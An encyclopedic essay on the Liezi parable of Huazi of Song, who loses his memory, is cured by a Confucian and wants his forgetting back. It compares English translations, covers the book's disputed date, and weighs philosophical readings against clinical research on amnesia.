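# Huazi of Song, the man in the Liezi who was cured of forgetting and wanted it back

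## The story and the book it comes from

Huazi of Yangli is a character in the *Liezi*, one of the three classic books of early Daoism. His story, about a page long in English, is in the third of the book's eight chapters. He loses his memory in middle age, a Confucian scholar restores it, and Huazi goes after the man with a spear. Confucians prized ritual, study and remembrance of the past. Daoists distrusted much of that learning, so the choice of a Confucian to perform the cure is probably deliberate. In older English spelling, the man is Hua-tzu and the book is the *Lieh-tzu*.

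Huazi lives in Song, one of the small states of ancient China. In Graham's (1960) translation, *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, he receives a present in the morning and has forgotten it by evening, or gives one in the evening and has forgotten it by morning. In the street he forgets to walk, and at home he forgets to sit down. Today he does not remember yesterday, and tomorrow he will not remember today. The Chinese text calls his complaint 病忘 (*bing wang*), "sick with forgetting". *Wang* is broader than the English "forget" and also covers not attending to something, or letting it drop out of mind. This broader sense explains why he forgets to walk or sit down, since he has lost track of what he was doing rather than forgotten a fact about walking or sitting.

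His family call in a diviner, then a shaman, then a doctor, but none of them helps. Then a Confucian from Lu, the home state of Confucius, says that he can cure the illness. Graham translates him as "acting as his own go-between", which preserves the connotation of the Chinese 自媒 (*zimei*). The word is unflattering and suggests somebody arranging his own marriage instead of leaving it to a matchmaker. Huazi's wife and children offer the Confucian half of the family's property for his method, without asking Huazi.

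The Confucian says that divination, prayer and medicine cannot reach a sickness of this kind, and that he will try to reform Huazi's mind and change his thoughts (化其心，變其慮, *hua qi xin, bian qi lü*). First he runs three tests, none of which has anything to do with memory. When he strips Huazi, Huazi looks for his clothes; when he starves him, for food; and when he shuts him up in the dark, for light. The Confucian is delighted and tells the sons that their father is curable. The narrator doesn't explain this delight, but presumably a man who still wants things has something left in him for a healer to work on.

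The method is a secret handed down through the generations, so the Confucian sends the attendants away and shuts himself in with his patient for seven days. No one learns what he does there. A sickness of many years vanishes in a single morning. When Huazi regains his memory, he flies into a rage, throws out his wife, punishes his sons and chases the Confucian with a spear. The people of Song seize him and ask why.

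### What Huazi says

His answer is the heart of the story, and it has two halves, one about then and one about now. Then, when he was forgetting, he was 蕩蕩然不覺天地之有無 (*dangdangran bu jue tiandi zhi you wu*): "boundless, not noticing whether heaven and earth were there or not". Now he suddenly remembers, and decades of his life come up in a tangle of countless threads. He says what the threads are, in four pairs of opposites:

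- 存亡 (*cun wang*), survival and ruin
- 得失 (*de shi*), gain and loss
- 哀樂 (*ai le*), sorrow and joy
- 好惡 (*hao wu*), love and hate

Huazi pairs each bad thing in his complaint with a good one. If only painful memories troubled him, he would have listed just the ruins, the losses and the sorrows, but he also complains of the recoveries, the joys and the loves. He seems to find it as hard to bear things going well for him as going badly.

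He then repeats all four pairs, word for word, about the future, afraid that the survivals and ruins still to come, and the rest of the list, will throw his heart into the same disorder. Although his illness was one of memory, it had left him unable to dread the future as well as unable to regret the past. The cure has given him back both his past and a future in which things will happen to him and matter to him, though he does not predict that they will be bad.

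He ends by asking, 須臾之忘，可復得乎 (*xuyu zhi wang, ke fu de hu*), "a moment's forgetting, can I ever have it again?" He asks for only a moment, though his behaviour with the spear suggests that he would take the whole illness back.

A list elsewhere in the same chapter helps explain the four pairs. In Graham's translation, it gives eight "proofs of being awake": events and actions, gain and loss, sorrow and joy, birth and death. The verb for Huazi's recovery, 悟 (*wu*), can mean waking as well as understanding, and in Graham's version he wakes up. The pairs that then rush in on him are nearly the same as those on the list, with love and hate added.

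Huazi's account of his years of illness may not be reliable. The narrator says he could not remember one day the next, yet he tells the people of Song what those years were like. Perhaps the cure restored his memory of them too, or perhaps he is inferring what they were like from how bad the present feels. Nothing in the story shows which. His phrase "not noticing whether heaven and earth were there" also doesn't fit well with the three tests, in which he quickly noticed cold, hunger and darkness. Either the phrase is an exaggeration or it describes something narrower than total oblivion, such as taking no interest in the world beyond his body's needs.

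### Three English versions

Graham's translation is close, and so is most of Cleary's (2009), in *The Book of Master Lie*. Graham writes of "presents", while Cleary mentions only things that Huazi takes and gives, which is all the Chinese verbs require. In Graham the authorities arrest Huazi, while in Cleary the local people restrain him. The more important difference is in the first half of the speech, where Graham writes "boundless" and Cleary writes "serenely unaware", which adds a feeling. The Chinese word, *dangdang*, means vast and open, but in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, it also describes the easy mind of the gentleman, in contrast to the small man who is always fretting. The original may well hint at calm, but no more than that, and the verb that follows is a plain negative meaning that he did not notice.

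Wong (1995), in *Lieh-tzu*, goes much further. Her Huazi says that without his memory he was "carefree and happy", that he slept peacefully and woke without worries, and that he has come out of a good dream into a nightmare. None of this is in the Chinese. She also cuts the four pairs to three, dropping love and hate, and leaves out the fear of the future, so her Huazi is miserable only when he looks back. Johnston and Wang (2026), in the *Introduction* to their own translation, praise Wong's book as a "hermeneutical translation" that brings out the everyday usefulness of the *Liezi*. That may be fair to the book as a whole, but this story loses a lot. In her preface to the chapter, Wong asks which of two men is better off, one who has lost his worries along with his memory or one who still has both, yet she words the speech so that the first man is clearly better off.

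In Wong's version, Huazi says he was happy, so the story compares a pleasant life without memory to an unpleasant life with it. A reader can ask whether the pleasure was worth the loss of memory, but Huazi's own account is evidence of the pleasure. Graham's version gives no such evidence, and Cleary's gives none apart from one adverb. In these versions, Huazi says only that certain things that torment him now did not torment him then, because he did not notice them. He may not have noticed anything pleasant either. The case for his forgetting would then have to rest on relief, or on some value in the openness that *dangdang* suggests. A defender of Huazi would have to explain why not noticing is good for the person who does not notice, a question that readers who know only Wong's version will think is settled.

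Wong also changes how the cure comes about. In her version, Huazi thinks of someone who might help him, so he seeks the treatment he later resents. In the other two versions, his family arranges everything, which gives him a grievance against his wife and sons that Wong's Huazi lacks. Wong also calls the healer a "philosopher" rather than a Confucian, which removes most of the point of the last scene, where Confucius hears about the case.

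### Zigong and Yan Hui

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, hears the news, finds it very strange, and goes to tell his master. Confucius answers that this is beyond someone like Zigong, then tells another disciple, Yan Hui, to write it down. The story ends there, leaving readers to decide why Confucius reacts this way.

Both disciples were real people, and an early reader would have known them at once as a contrasting pair. Zigong was the clever talker, while Yan Hui was the favourite, poor, quiet and quick to understand. In the *Analects* Zigong admits that Yan Hui hears one thing and grasps ten, while he hears one thing and grasps two. The *Liezi* has the same pairing, and Confucius usually passes over Zigong and turns to Yan Hui in it, as he does at the end of Huazi's story. In the fourth chapter, in Cleary's translation, Confucius grants that Zigong (spelled "Zigeng") is more eloquent than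 he is but not capable of keeping silent, and that Yan Hui is more humane than he is but not capable of change. In another episode in that chapter, Confucius looks sad and Zigong does not dare to ask him why, so Yan Hui gets the explanation and passes it on. Zigong is so stunned by it that he goes home and thinks for seven days without food or sleep, until his bones stand out, and Yan Hui has to explain it again.

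Confucius appears favourably in the story even though it makes a Confucian look foolish. Graham attributes this to the book's date. Earlier Daoists, he argues, sometimes mocked Confucius and sometimes claimed him as an ally, but the *Liezi* dates from after Confucianism had won official recognition, and it always treats him as an ally, having him criticise his own doctrine. The *Liezi* entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a milder claim, that the book shows little interest in attacking Confucians and a good deal in reconciling the two schools. That seems right for most of the book, but chapter 3 is harsher. In the story directly after Huazi's, Laozi, the legendary founder of Daoism, calls the gentlemen of Lu the most abnormal people of all.

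### The *Liezi* and its date

Confucians and Daoists both wanted to find the Way (*dao*), the right course for a person and for a state. As Graham describes it, the Confucian Way was a moral code and a system of government, which people mastered through study, thought and discipline. Daoists held that thought was the problem. In their view, people divide the world into joy and sorrow, life and death, liking and dislike, then pursue one side of each division and mistake that pursuit for the Way. To return to it, they have to discard knowledge, stop making distinctions and respond to things as directly as an echo does. Graham warns that a spontaneous response is sound only in somebody who is fully alert to the situation, and gives anglers, charioteers and swimmers as examples. Huazi's pairs come from this common Daoist stock, although Huazi himself, standing still in the street, is unlike the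 alert people Graham describes.

The book takes its name from Lie Yukou, or Master Lie, who rides on the wind in the first chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist book of stories. By tradition he was a recluse in the state of Zheng. One source places him under a duke who died in 606 BCE, and another places him about two hundred years later, under a duke who reigned until 396 BCE. Liu Zongyuan, a Tang dynasty writer who died in 819, noticed the discrepancy and was the first to raise doubts about the book. Since then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps a majority of scholars have considered the *Liezi* a forgery, a late compilation passed off as an ancient text.

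Nobody disputes that the text people read today comes from Zhang Zhan, who wrote the first surviving commentary in about 370 CE. The imperial librarian Liu Xiang supposedly cut the book from twenty chapters to eight in the first century BCE, but there is almost no trace of it for a very long time afterwards. Zhang offers an explanation in his preface, which Zhou Daxing summarises in *《列子‧天瑞篇》的有生有化、不生不化說* (an essay on the first chapter). According to Zhang, his family had owned a copy, but only the last two chapters and the table of contents survived the wars of the early fourth century. The other chapters had to come from incomplete copies in other households, including that of a son-in-law of the philosopher Wang Bi. Even if this account is accurate, chapter 3, which contains Huazi's story, reached Zhang from someone else's incomplete copy.

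Graham dated the writing of the book to about 300 CE, which he described as the predominant view among scholars in China. He accepted that it contains some material from the third century BCE, and about a quarter of the text also appears in other early works. The later date places the book in what he called the second great creative period of Daoism, and he noted that spontaneity is as central to the book as it is to philosophers of the time such as Guo Xiang. He left the evidence for the date to a separate article, *The Date and Composition of Liehtzyy*, rather than giving it in his translation. One argument for a late date concerns chapter 3, whose opening tale, about the travels of King Mu, follows a chronicle that lay in a tomb until robbers opened it in about 280 CE. An author could have read the chronicle before it was buried, but only with some luck.

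Zhang also remarked that the ideas in the book often agree with the Buddhist scriptures, and Zhou starts from this comment in *《列子》與佛經*. Buddhism reached China only in the first centuries CE, so any passages that borrowed from it could not be early. Readers tend to suspect borrowing in chapter 3, with its talk of waking life as illusion. Agreement is weak evidence of borrowing, though, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the parallels as only suggestive.

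The fullest recent defence of the book comes from Ian Johnston, a retired neurosurgeon who translates from Chinese and Greek, and Wang Ping, who teaches classical Chinese literature at the University of New South Wales. The Chinese University of Hong Kong Press published their *The Liezi 列子 (Bilingual Edition)*, which includes the whole of Zhang's commentary, in February 2026. In their introduction they argue that suspicion of the book has grown over the centuries through unreliable methods and speculation, without any decisive new information. They collect 17 references to Lie Yukou in seven other early works and conclude that he was a real man who lived around 400 BCE. Some object that he has no biography in the *Shiji*, the great early history of China, but Johnston and Wang point out that neither does the philosopher Mo Di, whose existence no one doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy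 reports a related argument from Zhuang Wanshou, a modern editor of the text, that the *Analects* and the *Zhuangzi* are also the work of several hands over several centuries, yet scholars do not call them forgeries.

These are good reasons to drop the word "forgery", but they are much weaker evidence that the Huazi story is old. Even if Lie Yukou lived in 400 BCE, the story may have first been told seven centuries later, and no earlier version seems to survive. Mou Zhongjian (2007), in *《列子》與《列子注》之我見*, takes a middle position that is probably closest to the truth. He thinks that the book preserves parts of an ancient *Liezi*, and that Zhang edited it but cannot have written it, because his commentary disagrees with it too often. He places its thought as a whole between two philosophers of the third century CE, Xiang Xiu and Guo Xiang (d. 312), which puts the book's ideas close to Graham's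 date.

If the story does belong to that period, its first readers had lived through dangerous politics. Wong describes an age in which a man could be killed for his loyalty or for staying out of public life. In Wong's account, one of the poets known as the Seven Sages of the Bamboo Grove joked that it was safer to be drunk than to know what was going on.

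## What commentators and scholars have taken the story to mean

The narrator treats Huazi's forgetting as an illness until the Confucian cures it. Galvany (2023) takes nearly the opposite view in "The Oblivious against the Doctor", his chapter in *The Craft of Oblivion*, a collection he edited on forgetting and memory in ancient China. The chapter's subtitle assigns pathologies to remembering and virtues to forgetting. According to his summary, the chapter begins with several anecdotes from the *Liezi* that he reads as fierce attacks on the supposed virtues of memory and on the influential doctrines that upheld them. In his reading, being unable to forget harms people politically, ethically and in what they are able to know. He then analyses Huazi's story at length as a challenge to the ordinary view that memory is good and forgetting is a defect.

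### Memory as a Confucian duty

According to Galvany, Confucians relied on memory to keep their identity through change. Their moral training depended on recovering what earlier people had said and done, so students memorized texts and practiced ritual movements until their bodies had learned them. The ancestor cult gave each person a place in a family history much longer than a lifetime. A good Confucian had to remember his forebears, his master's teaching, his superiors' instructions, the rules of ceremony and the legacy of the ancient sages. The statesman Jia Yi (200–169 BCE) partly blamed the Qin dynasty's early collapse on its rulers' failure to learn from the past, and he quoted a saying that past events, if remembered, are a guide to future ones.

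Early Chinese writers mostly expressed remembering as not forgetting, which makes it sound like an obligation one might fail to meet. This usage is older than Confucius. *The WangBuwang Sequence and Positive Forgetting in Early Confucian Texts* (*Religions*, 2025) reports that a concordance to early bronze inscriptions has eight cases of *wang* ("forget") in "not forget", three in "not dare to forget" and one without a negative.

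Against this background, Huazi's first symptom, forgetting gifts, looks deliberately chosen. The *Records of the Rites*, a Confucian classic, makes it improper to receive without giving in return, so a man who cannot remember gifts drops out of the exchanges that tie households together. Next he forgets to walk and to sit, the sort of bodily conduct that ritual training was supposed to instill. The anger after the cure fits too. The narrator mentions nobody whom Huazi harmed while he was ill, but Huazi turns violent as soon as he is well, perhaps because love and hate came back with his memories.

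The Confucian's success is a difficulty for Galvany's view. The other healers had failed, and an author who simply wanted to mock Confucian learning could have made the Confucian fail too. Galvany could fairly easily answer that the satire is sharper if the successful cure is what harms Huazi. A harder problem is that no one in the story except Huazi suggests that he was better off before the cure.

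In chapter 4 of the *Liezi*, a physician judges a patient's supposed illness to be wisdom. The patient, Long Shu, tells the physician Wen Zhi that praise from his village does not make him proud, gain does not please him, loss does not worry him, and he lives in his own house as if it were an inn. He says this leaves him unable to serve a ruler or run a family. Wen Zhi stands him with his back to the light, looks into his chest and finds his heart empty, with six of its openings clear and one blocked. He concludes that Long Shu is nearly a sage, and that the blocked opening may be why he mistakes his wisdom for a disease.

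Wen Zhi's diagnosis supports Galvany's reading because it shows that the *Liezi* can treat an apparent illness as near-wisdom. It also concerns some of the same pairs as Huazi's story, such as gain and loss, and sorrow and joy. But Long Shu has not forgotten anything. He knows which house is his and which village he comes from, though he no longer feels attached to them. His near-wisdom does not depend on losing his memory, so the comparison also counts against Galvany's reading.

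Early Confucian texts also value some kinds of forgetting, so the contrast between Confucians who remember and Daoists who forget is too neat. According to *The WangBuwang Sequence and Positive Forgetting in Early Confucian Texts*, *wang* (forgetting) is useful in the *Analects*, the *Mengzi* and the *Xunzi* because it lets people set aside what is secondary and attend to what matters. What they set aside remains available for later. In a well-known passage of the *Analects*, Confucius says that he forgets to eat when he is absorbed in something, forgets his worries in his joy, and does not notice old age coming on. The article quotes the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun's comment that what one loses in such forgetting is "not awareness as such but attentive awareness". Huazi, by contrast, looks for food as soon as he is hungry and does not seem to be absorbed in anything else.

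Even the ancestor cult involved forgetting. K. E. Brashier, in another chapter of Galvany's volume, describes how families remembered recent ancestors as individuals and let older ones fade into the general lineage. None of this weakens Galvany's argument much, because the useful forgetting in the Confucian texts is selective and recoverable, and the 2025 article explicitly distinguishes it from oblivion. A Confucian could approve of such forgetting and still think that Huazi, who cannot remember yesterday, needs treatment.

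### The stories on either side

Huazi's story is the third of five consecutive stories in chapter 3 about people who are confused or seem to be. Read together, the stories suggest that nobody can judge who is sane.

In the first, Mr Yin, a rich man of Zhou, works his servants from dawn until dark. One old servant groans all day, then dreams every night that he is a king, with palaces and feasts. When someone pities him, he replies that half of life is day and half is night, and he has nothing to complain of. Mr Yin, worn out by managing his property, dreams every night that he is a servant whom people scold and beat. A friend tells him that he cannot expect to be well off both awake and asleep. Mr Yin lightens his servants' work and reduces his own worries, and both men get some relief.

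In the next story, a woodcutter of Zheng kills a deer, hides it, forgets where, and decides he must have dreamed it all. Another man overhears him talking about it and finds the deer. That night the woodcutter has a real dream about where the deer is and who took it, and he goes to court. The judge splits the deer between them. The ruler asks his chief minister about the case, and the minister answers that only the Yellow Emperor or Confucius could tell waking from dreaming, and that since both are dead, the judge's decision will have to do.

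The story after Huazi's is about Mr Pang's son, who hears singing as weeping, sees white as black, tastes sweet as bitter and takes wrong for right. His father sets out to find a cure in Lu, where Huazi's healer came from. On the way he meets Laozi, who asks how he knows that his son is the deluded one. Laozi says that everybody is confused about right and wrong, and that nobody notices an illness everybody has. If the whole world had minds like the boy's, the father would be the exception. Laozi admits that his own words may be deluded too, and sends him home.

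The last of the five is about a man born in Yan who grew up in Chu and goes home in old age. As he passes through the state of Jin, his companions tell him as a joke that this is Yan. They point out his village shrine, his family's house and finally his ancestors' graves, and he weeps uncontrollably. Then they laugh and tell him the truth, and he is ashamed. When he reaches the real graves, he feels less. This story does support Galvany, because it makes the man's piety towards his ancestors depend on what he believes he is looking at. He grew up elsewhere, so he can hardly have been remembering the place.

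The sequence makes it harder to take the family's side against Huazi without argument. If Mr Pang cannot be sure that his son is ill, Huazi's wife and sons should perhaps have been less sure about Huazi. But if there is no neutral standard of sanity, nobody can call remembering a pathology either, which undermines Galvany's reading as well as the family's. Huazi also differs from Mr Pang's son in having known both conditions as an adult. He complains that remembering torments him, and does not argue that his forgetful view of the world was as accurate as anyone else's.

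The chapter is less relativist than Laozi's speech makes it sound. Mr Yin and his servant both end up better off by reducing work and worry. The servant's contentment also depends on memory, since his nights as a king can console him by day only if he remembers them. Huazi, while he was ill, would have forgotten such dreams by morning.

### Huazi and the sages who forget

Chapter 2 of the *Liezi* describes forgetting as something a person achieves, which is the best reason for thinking that Huazi only resembles a sage. In it, Liezi recounts his training. After three years he did not dare to think of right and wrong or speak of benefit and harm, and his teacher glanced at him once. After five he was thinking and speaking of them again, and the teacher smiled. After seven his thoughts came without right or wrong, and the teacher let him share his mat. After nine he no longer knew which rights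 and wrongs were his and which were other people's. His senses ran together, he did not notice what his body leaned on or his feet stood on, and he drifted on the wind like a dry leaf.

"Did not notice" is *bu jue* (不覺), the same phrase that Huazi uses about heaven and earth. The two end states sound alike, but Liezi took nine years to reach his. Sage, in *Annihilation of the Heart*, treats non-perception as an ideal of the whole *Liezi*. On his account, people have to modify their perception gradually to unify their spirit (*shen*) and become an "utmost human", someone with special powers who is in touch with the forces that formed the world. Huazi went through no such process but fell ill in middle age.

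The most famous case of cultivated forgetting is in chapter 6 of the *Zhuangzi*. Yan Hui, the disciple who writes down Huazi's story in the *Liezi*, tells Confucius that he is making progress because he has forgotten benevolence and righteousness. Confucius says this is good but not enough, and gives the same answer when Yan Hui later reports that he has forgotten rites and music. On a third visit, Yan Hui says he can "sit and forget" (坐忘, *zuowang*). He has let go of his limbs and body, driven out perception and intellect, and become one with what Burton Watson translates as the "Great Thoroughfare". Confucius is startled and asks to become his follower.

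Yan Hui forgets the Confucian curriculum item by item, which is close to what Galvany finds in the *Liezi*. But Yan Hui returns each time remembering what he reported before and how far he has got, which Huazi could not have done.

Scholars disagree about what "forget" means in this passage. Bai's *Forgetting* (2025), from the same special issue of *Religions*, sets out the main positions. Chen Guying starts from a remark elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi* that one forgets one's feet when the shoes fit. On his view, Yan Hui forgets rites and music by performing them until they are entirely comfortable. Wang Bo thinks forgetting means expelling something from the mind, as when a would-be sage called Buliang Yi expels the world after three days of instruction, particular things after another seven, and life itself after nine more. Yong Huang thinks both are partly right, and asks in each case whether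 the forgotten thing still exists afterwards, as Yan Hui's body does and his preconceptions do not.

Huazi does not fit any of these accounts well. Someone whose shoes fit forgets his feet but keeps walking, whereas Huazi forgets to walk. He does not expel his memories either, since they all come back in one morning, apparently intact. His seven days shut up with the Confucian may parody Buliang Yi's retreat in reverse, although seven days is a common span in these stories.

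Bai also points out that the *Zhuangzi* condemns some forgetting. In one story, Zhuangzi follows a strange bird into a chestnut grove with his crossbow. He sees a cicada so pleased with its patch of shade that it has forgotten itself, a mantis so intent on the cicada that it has forgotten its own body, and the bird so intent on the mantis that it has forgotten its true nature. Zhuangzi then realises that he has done the same. The keeper chases him out, and he is miserable for three days. Bai attributes this kind of forgetting to a mind so fixed on gain or fame that it has forgotten the Way. Huazi's forgetting is different, since the narrator gives no hint that he was chasing anything. But it does put him in danger, as the cicada's does, because it leaves him standing in the road.

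The closest parallel is the story of a drunken man, which appears in the second chapter of the *Liezi* and the nineteenth of the *Zhuangzi* ("Mastering Life" in Watson's *The Complete Works of Chuang Tzu*). The man falls from a moving cart and survives. His bones and joints are like anyone else's, but his spirit is whole (全, *quan*). He did not know that he was riding and does not know that he has fallen, so he feels no fear. The speaker concludes that if a man can get this much wholeness from wine, he can get far more from Heaven, and that nothing can harm the sage because he takes shelter there.

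Here the text itself ranks two states that look alike from outside. Drunkenness does protect the man, but it is the lesser kind of wholeness, and it wears off. The poet Tao Yuanming (365?–427), who lived around the same time, thought better of drink. Michael Ing, also in Galvany's volume, describes how Tao used ale to loosen the boundary between himself and others and to forget for a while that he would die. But on the ranking in the *Liezi*, illness presumably belongs with wine, since it came to Huazi through no effort of his own and a stranger could take it away in a week.

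His behaviour during and after the cure bears on this, but his search for clothes, food and light proves little. As Bai notes, the *Zhuangzi* does not object to food or rest, and in its lost age of perfect virtue people enjoyed what they ate and wore. A sage would also look for a coat in the cold. The tests do show that Huazi could still prefer one thing to another. When Yan Hui explained sitting and forgetting, Confucius remarked that Yan Hui must then be free of preferences, and the word for preference (好, *hao*) is the one translated as "love" in Huazi's last pair. Huazi's likes and dislikes had survived his illness, but they stayed small because he had no remembered past to apply them to.

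The violence is better evidence, but only up to a point. A defender of Galvany's reading can reply that Huazi picked up the spear after the cure, so his rage is evidence about remembering and not about the years before. That is fair, but the rage does show that those years had taught him nothing he could use once his memory returned. The *Zhuangzi* version of the passage about the drunken man adds that even an angry man bears no grudge against a tile that falls on him, whereas Huazi bears one against his wife, his sons and a man who thought he was helping.

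Zhang Zhan's preface to the *Liezi* suggests a similar reading, though it summarizes the whole book rather than commenting on Huazi. In the passage Zhou quotes, Zhang writes that the spirit always stays whole through stillness, while thoughts destroy themselves by fastening on things. His word for "whole" is the one used in the drunken man's story. Lin Li-chen's *張湛「貴虛」論及其與玄佛思想之交涉* (2001) traces Zhang's philosophy of "valuing emptiness" partly to Buddhist ideas of extinction and impermanence, and Mou argues that by emptiness Zhang meant a way of holding the mind, not an entity outside it. Huazi's "tangle of countless threads" fits Zhang's description of thoughts fastening on things well, but Zhang's remedy would be stillness, which doesn't require forgetting.

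On balance, the view that Huazi's illness only resembles wisdom fits the *Liezi* best, and it is compatible with most of Galvany's reading. The author could have thought both that Confucians overvalue memory and that amnesia is a poor way to be rid of it. The view's main weakness is that nobody in Huazi's story makes the comparison with Heaven. Readers have to supply it from chapter 2, unless Yan Hui was chosen for the ending to suggest it.

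### Why Confucius passes over Zigong

Graham observes that the *Liezi* criticises Confucianism through the mouth of its founder, which explains why Confucius takes Huazi seriously. In the deer story, a page earlier, Confucius is already dead, and the minister names him as one of the two men who could tell waking from dreaming. Huazi's case raises much the same question, but Confucius, who is alive in this story, gives no ruling and only decides which disciple should have the case.

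An exchange in the *Analects* explains why Zigong was a bad choice. Confucius asked him whether he thought his master was someone who studies a great deal and remembers it. Zigong said yes, and asked if that was wrong. Confucius said it was, because he had one thread running through everything. The character for "remember" in that exchange is 識, which Huazi also uses when he complains that he suddenly remembers the past. Zigong had mistaken having many memories for wisdom, so he would naturally find it strange that anyone would want to lose them. If someone did persuade him, he might make the opposite mistake and think that wisdom meant having no memories.

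If this Yan Hui is the one in the *Zhuangzi*, who learned to sit and forget, he would make neither mistake. He could recognise what Huazi had lost and also see that Huazi had never learned how to get it. The author probably expected readers to think of that Yan Hui. Zhang Zhan remarked that the *Liezi* especially resembles the *Zhuangzi* in wording and examples.

The author may have intended a joke in having Confucius ask for a written record of a story in praise of forgetting. But the request agrees with what Confucius tells Yan Hui at the start of chapter 4, in the conversation that later stuns Zigong. There he says that true joy and true knowledge are without joy and without knowledge, and that a person who has reached them can do anything. He then asks why anyone should need to throw away the *Odes*, the *Documents*, the rites and the music.

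## Whether Huazi was better off without his memory

Huazi never says outright that he was better off ill, but neither his speech nor his spear makes much sense unless he thinks so. His reasoning seems to run like this:

1. Remembering has thrown his heart into turmoil, and he expects more of it.
2. Forgetting brought him no turmoil.
3. Of two conditions, the one with less turmoil is better for him.
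4. So he was better off forgetting.

Huazi is the best judge of whether he is in turmoil, but he has only just been cured, and twenty or thirty years (in Graham's translation) have come back to him at once. Most people experience their gains and losses one at a time, with years to adjust. Huazi did too until middle age, and the story mentions no complaint from him about it. He has lived in three conditions (ordinary memory, forgetting, and the sudden return of everything), but he compares only the last two in his speech. If the suddenness caused the turmoil, it might have settled in a month, and his fear that the future will be just as bad is a guess he makes while the turmoil is at its worst.

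Premise 3 is also more disputable than it looks, because the forgetting took away Huazi's joys along with his sorrows. The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have accepted it, since he held that pleasure reaches its limit once pain and disturbance are gone. But he also valued memory. While dying in great pain, he wrote to a friend that he set his joy in remembering their conversations against the pain. Huazi could not have done that while he was ill. Anyone who thinks that joy, or knowing the truth about one's life, matters for its own sake will want to count those losses too.

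### Huazi as a witness

A test in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* seems to favour Huazi. In the second chapter, Mill says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, notes that Mill lets only experienced and competent assessors measure the quality of a pleasure, or even its quantity. Mill applies the same test to whole ways of living. He says it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question. Huazi has lived both with and without his memory, while his wife, his sons and the Confucian have only lived with theirs, and he prefers forgetting.

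Mill thought that people who had known both a life that used their higher faculties and one that did not would choose the first, even if it left them more discontented. He did allow that some people are so unhappy that they would exchange their lot for almost any other, "however undesirable in their own eyes". This describes Huazi rather well when he takes up his spear, and Mill would not take such a wish to show which life is better. Huazi's preference alone would also not settle the question for Mill, who wanted the agreement of almost everyone who had experienced both.

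A more serious worry is that Huazi may not know what his forgetful years were like. If he remembers nothing from them, he will recall no distress, however bad they were. Some sedatives leave patients able to wince and complain during a procedure but unable to remember it afterwards, and a patient asked about it the next day may well say it went fine. Huazi could likewise be mistaking a lack of memories for a memory of calm.

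Huazi is a real witness to his years of illness if the cure restored his memory of them, and "twenty or thirty years" is long enough to include them. A man who was guessing what those years were like would probably say that he had been at peace, and Huazi does not. This is some evidence that he remembers something, though an author who wanted a Daoist-sounding speech would have written the same words.

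The best witness would have been Huazi himself while he was still forgetful. Miklitz, Fliessbach and McCormick (2024), in *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia*, use the distinction between the experiencing self, who feels things as they happen, and the remembering self, who judges them later. For people with dementia, they reject a view from happiness research that a person who cannot form an overall judgement cannot be called happy or unhappy. They propose asking patients several times a day how they feel at that moment. In one study they describe, 12 patients with advanced dementia answered yes-or-no questions about sadness and anxiety over six weeks, and their answers were consistent and matched what the staff observed. Miklitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet collected such data on happiness in dementia.

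Nobody in the story asks Huazi how he feels while he is sick. The only distress the narrator reports from those years is that of his family, who in Graham's translation "were troubled about it".

### Whether losing memory brings peace

Clinical research cannot show what was wrong with Huazi, because he is a character in a parable and the author doesn't explain his illness or his cure. But it can test the general claim behind his second premise, that distress ends when a person forgets its cause.

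In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) tested whether emotions outlast the memory of what caused them. They studied patients with damage to both sides of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming lasting memories. The study compared five patients with five healthy people, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Both groups watched sad and funny film clips on separate days. The sad clips included a funeral scene from *Steel Magnolias*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. In a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the healthy group remembered about six to eight times as many details as the patients. Everyone also rated their feelings before the clips, straight after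 them, after the memory test, and about half an hour later. All five patients still felt the emotion at the end. One woman remembered no details of the sad clips but stayed sad for well over half an hour.

Sadness lingered longer in the patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein explains this by saying that people who don't know why they are sad cannot deal with it. Another patient said that when she feels really sad she has "to find out why". The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out to National Geographic that the researchers could have tested Feinstein's explanation by telling the patients why they were sad, but did not.

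Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel ran a larger version in 2014, with 17 people who had Alzheimer's disease and 17 who did not. According to Medical Xpress' *Alzheimer's patients can still feel the emotion* (2014), a University of Iowa release, participants watched 20 minutes of sad and then happy films, and took a memory test about five minutes later. Four of the patients could recall no facts about the films, and one did not remember watching any. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three of them were still sad half an hour later, according to Discover. Across the patients, those who remembered less about the films stayed sad for longer.

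These results partly weaken Huazi's case. They suggest that the gains and losses of an ordinary day could have upset him even after he had forgotten them, without his knowing why. But the researchers followed a mood for half an hour, while Huazi complains about decades of accumulated events. Neither experiment shows that an old grief goes on hurting for years after a person has lost all memory of it.

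His dread of the future fits the research better. Miklitz and colleagues explain that the brain system that supports memories of particular events also supports imagining future ones, so patients who lose one ability tend to lose much of the other. Huazi's fear of future gains and losses returned on the same morning as his memory of past ones. Love and hate are probably the weakest items on his list. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, points out that people with profound amnesia can still learn which experiences are good or bad for them and choose accordingly.

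Severe amnesia can also be a torment. In 1985, a brain infection left Clive Wearing, an English musician in his mid-forties, with a memory span of seconds and almost no memory of his past. In *The Abyss*, Sacks (2007) describes the journal in which Wearing wrote every few minutes that he was now awake for the first time, crossing out the previous entry as false. Wearing told his wife, Deborah, that it was like being dead, and she called his condition "a never-ending agony". Like Huazi, he might be said not to have noticed whether heaven and earth were there, but he found it unbearable.

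Until recently, Wearing's sense of perpetually waking up looked peculiar to him. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment'* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three more patients with it, aged 45 to 54, all with severe amnesia from inflammation of the brain. One said he felt lost, as if he were "here without being here". Another felt that she was "re-existing" after a long absence. Servais and colleagues note that people with Alzheimer's disease do not usually report this, and suggest that a gradual loss may give the brain time to adapt. The *Liezi* doesn't say how quickly Huazi's illness came on.

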